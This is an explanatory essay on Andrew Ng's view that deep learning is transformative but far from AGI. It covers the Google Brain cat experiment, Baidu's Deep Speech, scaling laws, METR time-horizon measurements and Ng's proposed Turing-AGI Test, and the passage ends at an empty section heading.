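# Andrew Ng's view of deep learning as powerful but far from AGI

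## Andrew Ng, Google Brain and the 2012 cat paper

Andrew Ng (born 1976) is a British-American computer scientist known for his research and online courses on deep learning. He taught at Stanford University, led the early Google Brain project, co-founded the course company Coursera in 2012 and was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. He later founded DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose newsletter carries his letters on the state of AI.

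Deep learning is a way of training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, or neurons. Training on data adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called parameters or weights. In a deep network, each layer builds on the features found by the one below. In supervised learning, the network trains on examples labelled with the right answer, such as images labelled "cat". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the training procedure has to find structure in the data.

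Ng has long held that deep learning will change every industry, as electricity once did. He has also consistently said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is far off. In 2015 he compared working to prevent evil AI to working to prevent overpopulation on Mars.

Google Brain began with Ng's conviction about scaling, or improving a system by enlarging the network, the data and the computing power. In small experiments at Stanford, his group had seen a range of models improve as they grew. While consulting for Google, Ng helped set up a neural-network effort there called Project Marvin, named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and funded by X, Google's experimental laboratory. According to the New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Ng described the project to the Google engineer Jeff Dean in an office kitchen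 in early 2011. Dean joined part-time, and the two brought in Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience, and then Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, as the first intern. Google's engineers soon called the project Google Brain. Ng left in its second year.

### How the network learned

Le led the experiment that made the project famous. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment, which tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. Part of the motive came from neuroscience, where some researchers conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one kind of object or even to one person. If a network could develop such a unit without labels, a baby might in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

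The training data consisted of 10 million colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a random frame from a different YouTube video. The videos were chosen at random, and cats appeared in the frames only because they are common on YouTube. X gives a different version in *Brain*, its own history of the project, in which the team fed the network thumbnails of cats. Faces were not especially frequent in the frames. When the team ran a standard face detector over 100,000 random patches, it found faces in less than 3% of them.

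Each image passed through three stages of the same design, and each stage had three steps:

- **Filtering.** Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of its input, 18 by 18 pixels at the first stage. Training adjusts these weights.
- **Pooling.** Each unit combines the filter outputs from a 5-by-5 neighbourhood by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Its output therefore changes little when a pattern moves slightly.
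- **Contrast normalization.** The network subtracts from each value a weighted average of its neighbours, then divides by the strength of the activity around it. This evens out differences between strong and weak contrast.

The network has nine layers if each step is counted as a layer. Many image networks apply one filter at every position in the image, a design known as convolution. Le and colleagues instead gave each position its own weights. They considered this closer to biology, and it allowed the network to learn to tolerate changes other than shifts in position. It also made the network very large, with about 1 billion parameters, compared with around 10 million in other large networks of the time.

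Training consisted of finding weights that minimize this quantity:

$$\sum_{x} \big( R(x) + \lambda \, S(x) \big)$$

The two terms are

$$R(x) = \lVert x - W_2 f \rVert^2, \qquad S(x) = \sum_{j} \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j f^2}, \qquad \text{with } f = W_1^{T} x$$

The sum runs over all training examples $x$. The weights $W_1$ turn an example into a set of filter outputs, $f$, and the weights $W_2$ reconstruct an approximation of the example from those outputs. The first term, $R(x)$, is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. It forces the filters to keep the important information in the image.

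The second term, $S(x)$, is a sparsity penalty. $H_j$ holds the fixed weights that the $j$-th pooling unit applies to the squares of the filter outputs, so each square root is roughly the output of one pooling unit, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The penalty is low when most pooling units are close to zero. It is also lower when similar filters share a pool. For example, if two filters each output 1 for some image and the pooling weights are 1, the penalty is √2, about 1.41, when the filters are in the same pool and 1 + 1 = 2 when they are in separate pools. Training can lower the penalty by grouping filters that tend to respond together, and a pool of similar filters keeps responding when the image changes a little. The number $\lambda$, which the team set at 0.1, balances the two terms, neither of which refers to faces, cats or any other category.

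A network of this size did not fit on one computer. The team split each copy across 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on its own share of the images. The copies sent their weight updates to central servers and fetched the latest weights without waiting for one another, so a slow machine held up only one copy. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, the software Google had built for this purpose. The run took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

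### What the neurons detected

After training, the team looked for neurons that happened to respond to faces. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random other objects. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted an output above the threshold as "face", and recorded the best accuracy. They repeated this with test sets for cat faces and human bodies.

About 65% of the images in each set were distractors, so a program that always answers "no" scores 64.8%. To see how well a simple method could do, the team also took 100,000 random patches from the training images, matched each one as a template against the test images, and kept the best. They called these templates linear filters.

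| Test | Always "no" | Same network, untrained | Best linear filter | Best trained neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

The trained neurons also beat two other label-free methods that the team ran at large scale. On faces, the best rival reached 72.5%.

Two further experiments support the claim that the face neuron had learned something about faces. It still responded to faces when the team shifted, resized or rotated them in depth, though they tested only ten faces for each kind of change. The ability also came from the faces in the training data, not from the network's design alone. When the team removed every training image in which a detector found a face and trained the network again, the best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly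 below the best linear filter.

The cat result is more modest than its fame suggests. The test had 28,409 images, 10,000 of them cats. Answering "no cat" for every image would misclassify 10,000, while the best cat neuron misclassified roughly 7,200. That is a real improvement for a single unit that no one had trained to find cats, but it is far from reliable recognition.

Labels also played a part after training. The network had no output marked "cat", so the researchers found the cat neuron by testing the neurons against labelled images. They used the same images to choose its threshold and report its score. Picking the best of many candidates in this way can make a result look better than it is. The untrained network's best neuron, picked in the same way, reached only 66.0% on cats. So selection explains about one point of the gain over 64.8%, and training explains most of the rest. The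 experiment showed that a cat-sensitive feature can form without labels, but people still needed labelled pictures to identify it.

Detecting cat faces is also not the same as understanding cats. The test measured only whether the neuron could distinguish cat faces from other random images. It did not separately measure whether the neuron could tell cats from dogs or foxes, and it did not cover how cats move or what they eat. In *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, Markoff (2012) quoted Dean making a stronger claim to The New York Times: "It basically invented the concept of a cat." The blurry cat picture that ran with such stories came from a numerical search for the image that would make the neuron respond most strongly, so it shows the pattern of shapes and shading that the neuron detects.

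Ng was more careful than most journalists who covered the work. He told Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to the brain's synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". He and his co-authors noted that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as their network.

### How much the unlabelled data helped

The practical case for the method rested on a different test, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted by hand into thousands of categories. Le and colleagues first trained their network without labels, this time on images from both YouTube and ImageNet, a step known as unsupervised pretraining. They then added a classifier on top and trained the whole network on ImageNet's labels. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights, using the labels alone.

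| Version of ImageNet | Previous best | Network with labels only | Network with unlabelled pretraining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, about 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| 2011, about 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The figures are the percentage of images that the network classified correctly. They are low but far above chance, since a random guess among 22,000 categories is right less than 0.005% of the time. The comparisons with earlier work are slightly rough because each group split the images into training and test sets differently.

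The headline figure came from the larger set, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative improvement of 70%. In the company's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) credited that improvement to the vast amounts of unlabelled web data they had used to supplement a limited set of labelled data. But in the control experiment, the network reached 13.6% without any pretraining on unlabelled data, a relative improvement of 46%. Training a very large network on labelled images therefore accounted for 4.3 of the 6.5 percentage points gained, or about two thirds.

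On the smaller set, the network scored 16.1% without pretraining on unlabelled data, just short of the earlier record, and 19.2% with it, which beat the record. Pretraining added fairly similar amounts on the two sets, 3.1 points on the smaller and 2.2 on the larger, but the earlier record on the larger set's 22,000 categories was much weaker. The 70% figure is therefore mostly due to something other than the unlabelled data.

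### What followed

Within months, another group showed how well a network could learn from labelled images alone. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their December 2012 paper) described the network now known as AlexNet. The group entered an annual ImageNet contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training images. Allowed five guesses per image, AlexNet's entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

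AlexNet learned from labels only. It had 60 million parameters, about one seventeenth as many as the cat network, partly because it was convolutional and reused its filters across the image. It trained in five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a slightly deeper version on the 2009 ImageNet set, which has about 10,000 categories, and it named the right category for 32.6% of images. Google's network, which also learned from unlabelled data, had scored 19.2% on that set.

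This result supported Ng's belief in large networks and large datasets, but it counted against the idea that the data could do without labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected unsupervised pretraining to help, but left it out to keep their experiments simple. Looking back in 2017, they called the big labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient" in the success of neural networks. Computer vision researchers switched to supervised deep learning within a year or two. Ng later conceded that nearly everyone in the field's early days, himself included, may have overestimated the short-term impact of unsupervised learning.

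Ng's Stanford group meanwhile returned to the cat experiment to make it cheaper. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), including Ng, repeated it on three machines with four GPUs each instead of Google's 1,000 machines. Ng had been advocating GPUs for some time. In his newsletter letter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, Ng (2026) recalled that Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave Ng's Stanford and Google teams resources for the work when few people thought it was a good idea.

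The replication succeeded. The new network had 1.8 billion parameters and a very similar design, and its best neurons scored 88.2% on faces and 73.0% on cats, against 64.7% for guessing. The group then trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same 10 million images, and it scored lower, with 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats. Coates and colleagues called the result surprising, and extensive tuning and a change to the larger network's design raised its scores only slightly. The experiment shows that making a network six times larger was not enough by itself to improve the results, at least with this method. It does not show that scaling fails in general, because the group did not also enlarge the data.

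Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) later supplied the missing data. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, they worked with Coates's group to train a 15-billion-parameter network without labels on about 99 million Flickr photographs. Some of its neurons responded to buildings, aircraft and text. But the paper presented only selected examples from unfinished work and gave no accuracy scores to compare with the earlier ones, so it remained unclear whether more data would have improved the larger network's results.

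In 2012 Ng told Markoff that it would be fantastic if researchers only needed to run current algorithms at a larger scale, but that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

A better method of learning without labels came from work on language. A network can learn from ordinary text by predicting each word from the words before it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the data supplies its own targets, so nobody has to label it. The cat network fits that description too, since its target was the image it had just received. But rebuilding an image the network has already received mostly requires an efficient way to store it, while predicting the next word often requires grammar, facts about the world and the ability to follow an argument. Larger networks trained on more text keep getting better at this prediction.

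In a 2015 paper, Le and Andrew Dai helped bring the idea into language research by pretraining networks on unlabelled text before training them on labelled examples. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT, which learned to predict the next word, and Google's BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words, made this the standard way to build language systems. Like the network in Le's ImageNet experiment, both were trained first without labels and then on labelled examples. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT's four authors, had helped show with AlexNet six years earlier how much a network could learn from labels alone.

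## Baidu and "AI is the new electricity"

By late 2016 Ng led an AI team of about 1,200 people at Baidu. While there, he summed up the practical half of his view in the slogan "AI is the new electricity". He explained the slogan in a talk to Stanford business students in early 2017. The Singju Post's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* is a transcript of that talk.

Ng said that electricity had replaced steam power in manufacturing about a century earlier and had also transformed transport, farming and healthcare. He expected AI to change industries just as widely. Economists call a technology with such broad effects a general-purpose technology. Baidu already used AI to run web search and advertising, approve consumer loans and route food deliveries. Ng thought finance was well on its way to being transformed, logistics about halfway and healthcare at the very beginning. He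 and his friends challenged one another to name a major industry that AI would not transform, and his best answer was hairdressing.

This claim can be true even if AI does not think as people do. Electricity became valuable through motors, lamps and refrigerators, and Ng likewise expected AI's value to come from its applications. In an interview for Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he said AI's main power was in "automation on steroids", not in building sentient robots.

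### From A to B

Ng told the students that almost all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, which he described as learning to get from an input A to an output B. His examples included:

| Input A | Output B |
|---|---|
| An email | Spam or not spam |
| A picture | Which of 1,000 kinds of object it shows |
| An audio clip | A transcript |
| An English text | A French translation |
| An advertisement and facts about a user | Whether the user will click |

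He illustrated the method with house prices. A single neuron can estimate a price from a house's size by fitting a straight line. In a larger network, some neurons might use the size and number of bedrooms to estimate how large a family the house suits, while others use the postcode to estimate the quality of local schools. A final neuron turns these estimates into a price. The developer does not have to choose the intermediate factors, because training finds useful ones given enough examples of A and B.

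Ng called such AI "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence. Even a self-driving car had to combine many mappings. One located other cars and another located pedestrians, while separate components predicted their movements and planned a route.

If algorithms were this simple and openly published, a company needed something else to protect its lead. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), written for Harvard Business Review, Ng named data and talent as the scarce resources. He estimated that leading teams could copy one another's software within two years but would find it very hard to get one another's data. Baidu trained its face recognition system on 200 million images, when the largest academic projects used perhaps 15 million. It sometimes launched products to collect data rather than revenue. A good product attracted users, the users generated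 data, and the data improved the product. Talent was scarce because each business needed someone to work out what A and B should be.

The electricity comparison was strained here because a power company sells the same current to everyone, while the systems Ng described needed new labelled examples and skilled staff for each task. The language models that followed fit the comparison better because they learn to predict the next word without labels, and one model can serve many industries. That prediction is still a mapping from A to B, with the text so far as A.

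### Deep Speech

Baidu's speech recognition work put Ng's method into practice. Earlier systems passed sound through a chain of hand-built stages, usually with a dictionary that broke words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, replaced most of this chain with one network that went from sound to letters. Ng was a co-author. The system works as follows:

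1. Software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time.
2. Three layers process each slice together with up to nine slices on either side.
3. A recurrent layer, which passes information from one slice to the next, runs through the recording both forwards and backwards. Its output for each moment can therefore draw on what came before and what comes after.
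4. The last layers combine the two passes and give each slice a probability for every letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank", which stands for no new character.

A transcript records what a speaker said but not when each letter occurred. Hannun and colleagues solved this with an existing method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It merges repeated characters and then deletes blanks, so "cc-aat" and "-c-att" both become "cat". Training minimizes

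$$-\log \sum_{\ell} \prod_{t} p(\ell_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the sound, $\ell$ is any sequence of characters and blanks that reduces to the correct transcript, and $p(\ell_t \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the sequence's character in slice $t$. Suppose a recording has two slices, the transcript is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and a blank 0.4 in each slice. The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" are all correct, and their probabilities add up to 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. Training raises this total, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins or define phonemes.

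The network's mistakes were often plausible spellings, such as "bostin" for "Boston". A separate language model, built from 220 million phrases of web text, corrected many of them by favouring likely sequences of words.

The results depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a standard test of telephone conversations, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 25.9% after training on 300 hours of calls. A more conventional system trained on the same collection did better, at 20.5%. With 2,300 hours, Deep Speech's error rate fell to 16.0%, the best published result, while the conventional system reached only 19.9% with 2,000 hours. Part of Deep Speech's gain came from averaging four networks instead of using one, but the results still resemble a graph that Ng drew for the Stanford students, in which older methods level off as data grows while large neural networks keep improving.

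To handle noisy speech, the team trained its system on more than 7,000 hours of recordings and mixed in background sounds. It also played noise through some speakers' headphones, because people change their voices to be heard over noise. On a noisy test set that Baidu had made, the system's error rate was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best of four commercial systems.

Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, extended the method to networks of up to 11 layers, trained on 11,940 hours of English or 9,400 hours of Mandarin. The main change for Mandarin was an output layer with about 6,000 characters. The team did not have to program in the language's tones. It compared the system with people on several tests:

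| Test | Deep Speech 2 error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 test set) | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| English with an Indian accent | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| English with a continental European accent | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| English recorded in noisy places | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Short Mandarin queries, against one person | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Short Mandarin queries, against five people working together | 3.7% | 4.0% |

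The system did best on clear speech, but people were much more accurate on noisy speech. The English tests used paid online workers, mostly in the United States, who may have been at a disadvantage with some accents. The Mandarin comparison with five people used only 100 queries, too few for a gap of 0.3 points to mean much.

### Two readings of the same results

Amodei and colleagues also trained a single network design on different amounts of English speech. The error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours, 13.8% with 1,200 and 8.5% with 12,000. They reported that the error rate fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data, although the first increase cut it by 53% and the second by 39%.

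Ng treated such results as proof of an engineering method. The lessons he drew from them in the Stanford talk were to collect more data, build larger networks, and pair machine learning researchers with supercomputing specialists. In an earlier interview with Garling (2015), *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, he had compared the method to a rocket that needs a large engine, the models, and plenty of fuel, the data.

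Dario Amodei, listed first on the Deep Speech 2 paper because the order was alphabetical, drew a larger conclusion. He now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he recalled joining Ng's group in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI. He found that the models kept improving as he increased the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training. At first he thought this might be specific to speech recognition.

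Between 2014 and 2017, he became convinced that the pattern was general after seeing it in other fields. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that OpenAI's first GPT model settled the matter for him. A network trained to predict text needed only a little further training to do many other tasks. He called this "halfway to everywhere". He thought most researchers had missed the pattern because they were concentrating on the problem in front of them.

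Amodei said that he had not measured the pattern precisely at Baidu. His former colleagues did so in Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published after Ng had left the company. They trained networks on successively larger portions of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, looking for the best size of network at each step. In all four fields, error followed a power law:

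$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha \, m^{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. The exponent $\beta$ usually fell between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07. Better network designs lowered $\alpha$ but did not noticeably change $\beta$. The gains from more data were therefore predictable but could require very large datasets, and Hestness and colleagues expected them to stop eventually at an error that no amount of data could remove.

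This directly supports Ng's reading, since a company can use the curve to decide whether more data is worth buying. It also supports Amodei's suspicion that the pattern was not peculiar to speech. But each network learned a single task, and lower error on one task does not show that a system will gain other abilities. Evidence of that came later, from language models. Amodei is also speaking from memory, and his company depends on scaling. The Deep Speech papers confirm the results he describes, but not what he concluded from them at the time.

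### The one-second rule

Ng also gave Baidu's product managers a rule for choosing what to automate. They had previously been told to assume that AI could do anything. In the 2016 article, Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He told the Stanford audience that the rule wrongly included some tasks and wrongly excluded others.

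Recognizing a face fits the rule. People do it almost instantly, and by early 2017 Baidu's headquarters was admitting staff by face recognition instead of entry cards.

The rule failed most clearly in software development. The managers used it to look for work that AI could do, and it would have led them to overlook programming, where AI agents now complete long tasks. Their success does not strictly contradict the rule, which covers only short tasks.

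METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "50% time horizon", the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours early in the year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

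A 40-hour week is 144,000 seconds, but that figure exaggerates the distance from Ng's rule because a model that succeeds half the time has not automated a job. Ng made a similar point about self-driving cars in 2015, when he told Garling that machine learning was good at raising accuracy from 90% to 99% but that reaching 99.99% was difficult.

Whether a computer can check the answer now seems a better guide to AI progress than how long the task takes. Ng had argued that AI progressed fastest on tasks people could do, partly because people could supply examples of the right output. Software can often check answers in code and mathematics, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, without an example answer for every problem. This works less well for tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI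 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models in METR's update did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### AI that helps to build AI

Agents that can work for days expose a weakness in the electricity comparison, because electricity does not carry out projects or design better generators. AI now does part of the research that produces its successors. In early 2026, Amodei said in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that AI wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. He called this a weak measure, because software engineering involves much more than writing code. Newsroom America reported that a November METR study suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR published the study only in heavily redacted form.

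This matters for Ng's account because talent was one of the two resources he considered scarce. If AI can supply some of the talent needed to improve AI, each generation may help produce the next one sooner, which the comparison with electricity gives no reason to expect.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) replied in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

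Ng's experience at Baidu supports them. He noted that hospitals had to replace film with digital X-rays before AI could learn from the images. Even at Baidu, managers and engineers had no established way to specify an AI product, so he asked managers to collect thousands of examples of what they wanted it to handle. Amodei partly agrees. He told Patel that large companies adopt AI tools months later than individual programmers because they need legal and security approval first. Yet he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, and Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025.

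The reply is more convincing for a hospital than for an AI company, whose researchers can start using a new model as soon as they have built it. At an AI company, the models' weaknesses may be the greater limit. METR's November update included a task from AI research, designing new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful.

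## What Ng means by AGI and why he thinks it is far away

Ng doubts that AGI is near, but he has wanted to build it since he was a teenager experimenting with neural networks. In December 2005, years before Google Brain, he co-organized a workshop on human-level AI at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. According to Stanford's page for the workshop, the organizers asked whether researchers could combine techniques that already worked in narrow areas into something more general. They were willing to start with "dog-level" or even "mouse-level" AI. The blogger yaroslavvb (2005) reported a similar suggestion from the event, that perhaps the field should try to match a rat first.

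### One learning algorithm

Much of Ng's hope came from the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a large part of human intelligence comes from a single learning procedure, or a few, which the brain applies to whatever signals it receives. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed an early version for the brain's sensory areas. If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to find the brain's algorithm, or an approximation to it, and give it data, rather than develop separate methods for sight, hearing and touch.

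The best-known evidence comes from experiments that rewired animals' brains. In 1992 Roe and colleagues redirected signals from a ferret's retina to its auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. According to the blogger tspeterkim, the auditory cortex learned to process the visual signals. Ng has described this work to his online students, along with a similar experiment in which the brain area for touch learned to see. He also cites people who acquire new senses. Blind people can learn to see to some degree through a grid on the tongue that turns a camera's image into a pattern of voltages. Ng's Stanford lab built a belt of buzzers that always vibrates on its north side, and wearers learn to sense directly where north is.

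These experiments show that the same brain tissue can learn to handle different inputs. They are weaker evidence for a single learning algorithm, because different areas might adapt in different ways. They also concern the senses more than reasoning or planning. In 2011 Ng's group added some support with computer models in which the same unsupervised learning algorithms reproduced features of cells in several sensory areas. Still, Ng told his students that he did not know whether the hypothesis was true and that he thought nobody knew what the algorithm was.

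Ng read many papers on the brain before and during his time at Google Brain. According to Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave at Davos that January, he found this reading "mostly not useful" because neuroscientists themselves barely understood how the brain works.

In his 2022 letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, written "nearly 17 years" after the workshop, Ng still expected some combination of learning algorithms, "likely yet to be invented", to reach AGI someday. He also wondered whether researchers could get further by scaling up existing methods, and mentioned self-supervised learning and sparse coding, which is related to the sparsity penalty in the cat paper.

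### The definition

In the 2022 letter, Ng's standard for AGI was the ability to "learn to perform any mental task that a typical human can". *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) defines AGI as "AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can".

The two wordings set different standards. A typical human cannot do original mathematics, but some humans can, so the newer version could require AI to match the best specialist in every field. The older version also includes learning in the definition, and Ng's examples suggest that he still intends this. In a February 2026 interview with Fast Company, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, his examples were writing a PhD thesis and learning to drive a truck. According to The AI Corner, he said in an interview that August that an AGI could write the thesis after the equivalent of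 five years of study, and could learn to drive a truck through an unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice.

The thesis example tests long, original work, and the truck example tests how quickly a system learns. Software trained on a million hours of rainforest driving might drive a truck well and still fail Ng's test. The comparison slightly favors people, though, because an adult who masters a truck in half an hour has already spent many years learning to see, move and judge distances, and has probably driven a car. A fair test would let the AI use its earlier training too.

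### Four reasons to expect a long wait

Ng's statements over the years contain four main premises:

1. AI needs far more data than people do, so people must learn in a different way.
2. Human-level AI requires breakthroughs that nobody has yet identified.
3. No existing technology is a path to AGI by itself.
4. Progress on narrow tasks is not necessarily progress toward AGI.

In 2015, Ng used translation to illustrate how much more data machines use than people. He told the interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that systems translating English into Chinese had learned from almost all the parallel texts in the world, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but were still far worse than human translators. He concluded that the human learning algorithm was "very different".

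AI still needs far more data than people do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, made the same complaint in September 2026. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. But the other half of Ng's example is out of date, because language models now translate well. They learned to do so despite inefficient training, so such training does not show that a system will fall short of people. It does matter for Ng's truck example, where he wants to test whether a system can learn quickly.

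Ng's claim that AGI needs unknown breakthroughs is harder to assess. He said in 2015 that human-level AI required "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and in January 2026 he was still waiting for breakthroughs. He may be right, but that doesn't establish when AGI will arrive, because an unknown idea could be found next year or in fifty years. To support "decades", Ng would need an argument about the speed of discovery, and AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to expect discoveries to come faster.

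The premise about existing technologies is true but weak. At Davos, Ng agreed with Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, that language models alone are not a path to AGI, and then said the same of any technology that exists today. Developers already combine language models with reinforcement learning, software tools and stored notes, and Ng's point leaves open whether such a combination could be enough. He also thinks scaling can still bring gains, and said at Davos that "we're still not yet done squeezing the juice" out of it.

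The distinction between narrow and general AI has held up worst. In 2022 Ng told his students that AI had made tremendous progress on single tasks such as web search, but that he was unsure whether it had made any toward AGI. That was a fair description of the systems he had built at Baidu, each of which learned one mapping from A to B, but it doesn't fit a language model that can write code, translate and answer legal questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. In February 2026 Ng himself said that "we are closer than before".

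*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes two attempts by other researchers to measure what is missing. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided intelligence into ten areas and scored OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57% of the standard set by a well-educated adult. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed their own list of ten abilities. They noted that models surpassed most people in areas such as mathematics but were well behind the average person at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. These gaps fit Ng's account, but both assessments predate the models that prompted the AGI claims of September 2026.

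### From centuries to decades

Ng's estimates appear to have shortened considerably:

| Date | Estimate | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Maybe hundreds", "maybe thousands" of years (Splinter) | AI that turns evil |
| 2022 | "No telling if or when" (*Artificial General Intelligence*) | AGI |
| February 2026 | "Many decades" (PYMNTS) | AGI |
| August 2026 | Decades (The AI Corner) | AGI |

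This change is partly a change of subject. In 2015 the interviewer asked whether Ng expected sentient AI within 40 years, and he did not give a date. When he spoke of centuries, he was referring to AI turning evil. The Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) reports that he described this danger as even more remote that December, changing his comparison from Mars to Alpha Centauri. He did say in the 2015 interview that computers might need hundreds of years to become creative, which is closer to a forecast about human-level ability.

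His forecast for AGI itself has changed less. In 2022 he told his students that it might take decades, centuries or longer. In his letter *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, apparently from early 2024, he wrote that it was "at least decades away", which does not rule out centuries. His 2026 forecast of "many decades" is hardly shorter, even though he now thinks AGI is closer. He has become more willing to acknowledge progress, but in these statements he neither identifies a result that changed his estimate nor explains how he arrived at it.

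### The Turing-AGI Test

In his January 2026 letter, Ng proposed a way to check claims of AGI. He called it the Turing-AGI Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation. Ng's version works as follows:

1. The test subject, an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
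2. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do through the computer. The subject does not know in advance what the work will be.
3. The subject does the work. In Ng's example, it trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng thinks the original Turing test rewards programs for fooling judges rather than for being intelligent. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He also objects to benchmarks with fixed questions, because developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a "narrow sliver of intelligence". It is much harder to tune a model for a test in which the judge can choose any task.

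Ng did not say how many judges or tasks the test needs. If there were only one judge, who chose call-centre work, an AI could pass just by being an excellent call-centre operator. The test would need many unrelated tasks to show that the AI's ability was general.

The test also covers only what a remote worker can do at a computer. A judge might include a driving simulator, but an AI could pass without being able to drive a real truck through a rainforest, which is one of Ng's own examples of AGI. In his earlier letter, Ng warned that the easiest way to achieve AGI might be to redefine it. He gave the example of a robot that journalists called self-aware after it recognized itself in a mirror. Journalists could similarly overstate what an AI had achieved by passing the Turing-AGI Test.

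### The claims of September 2026

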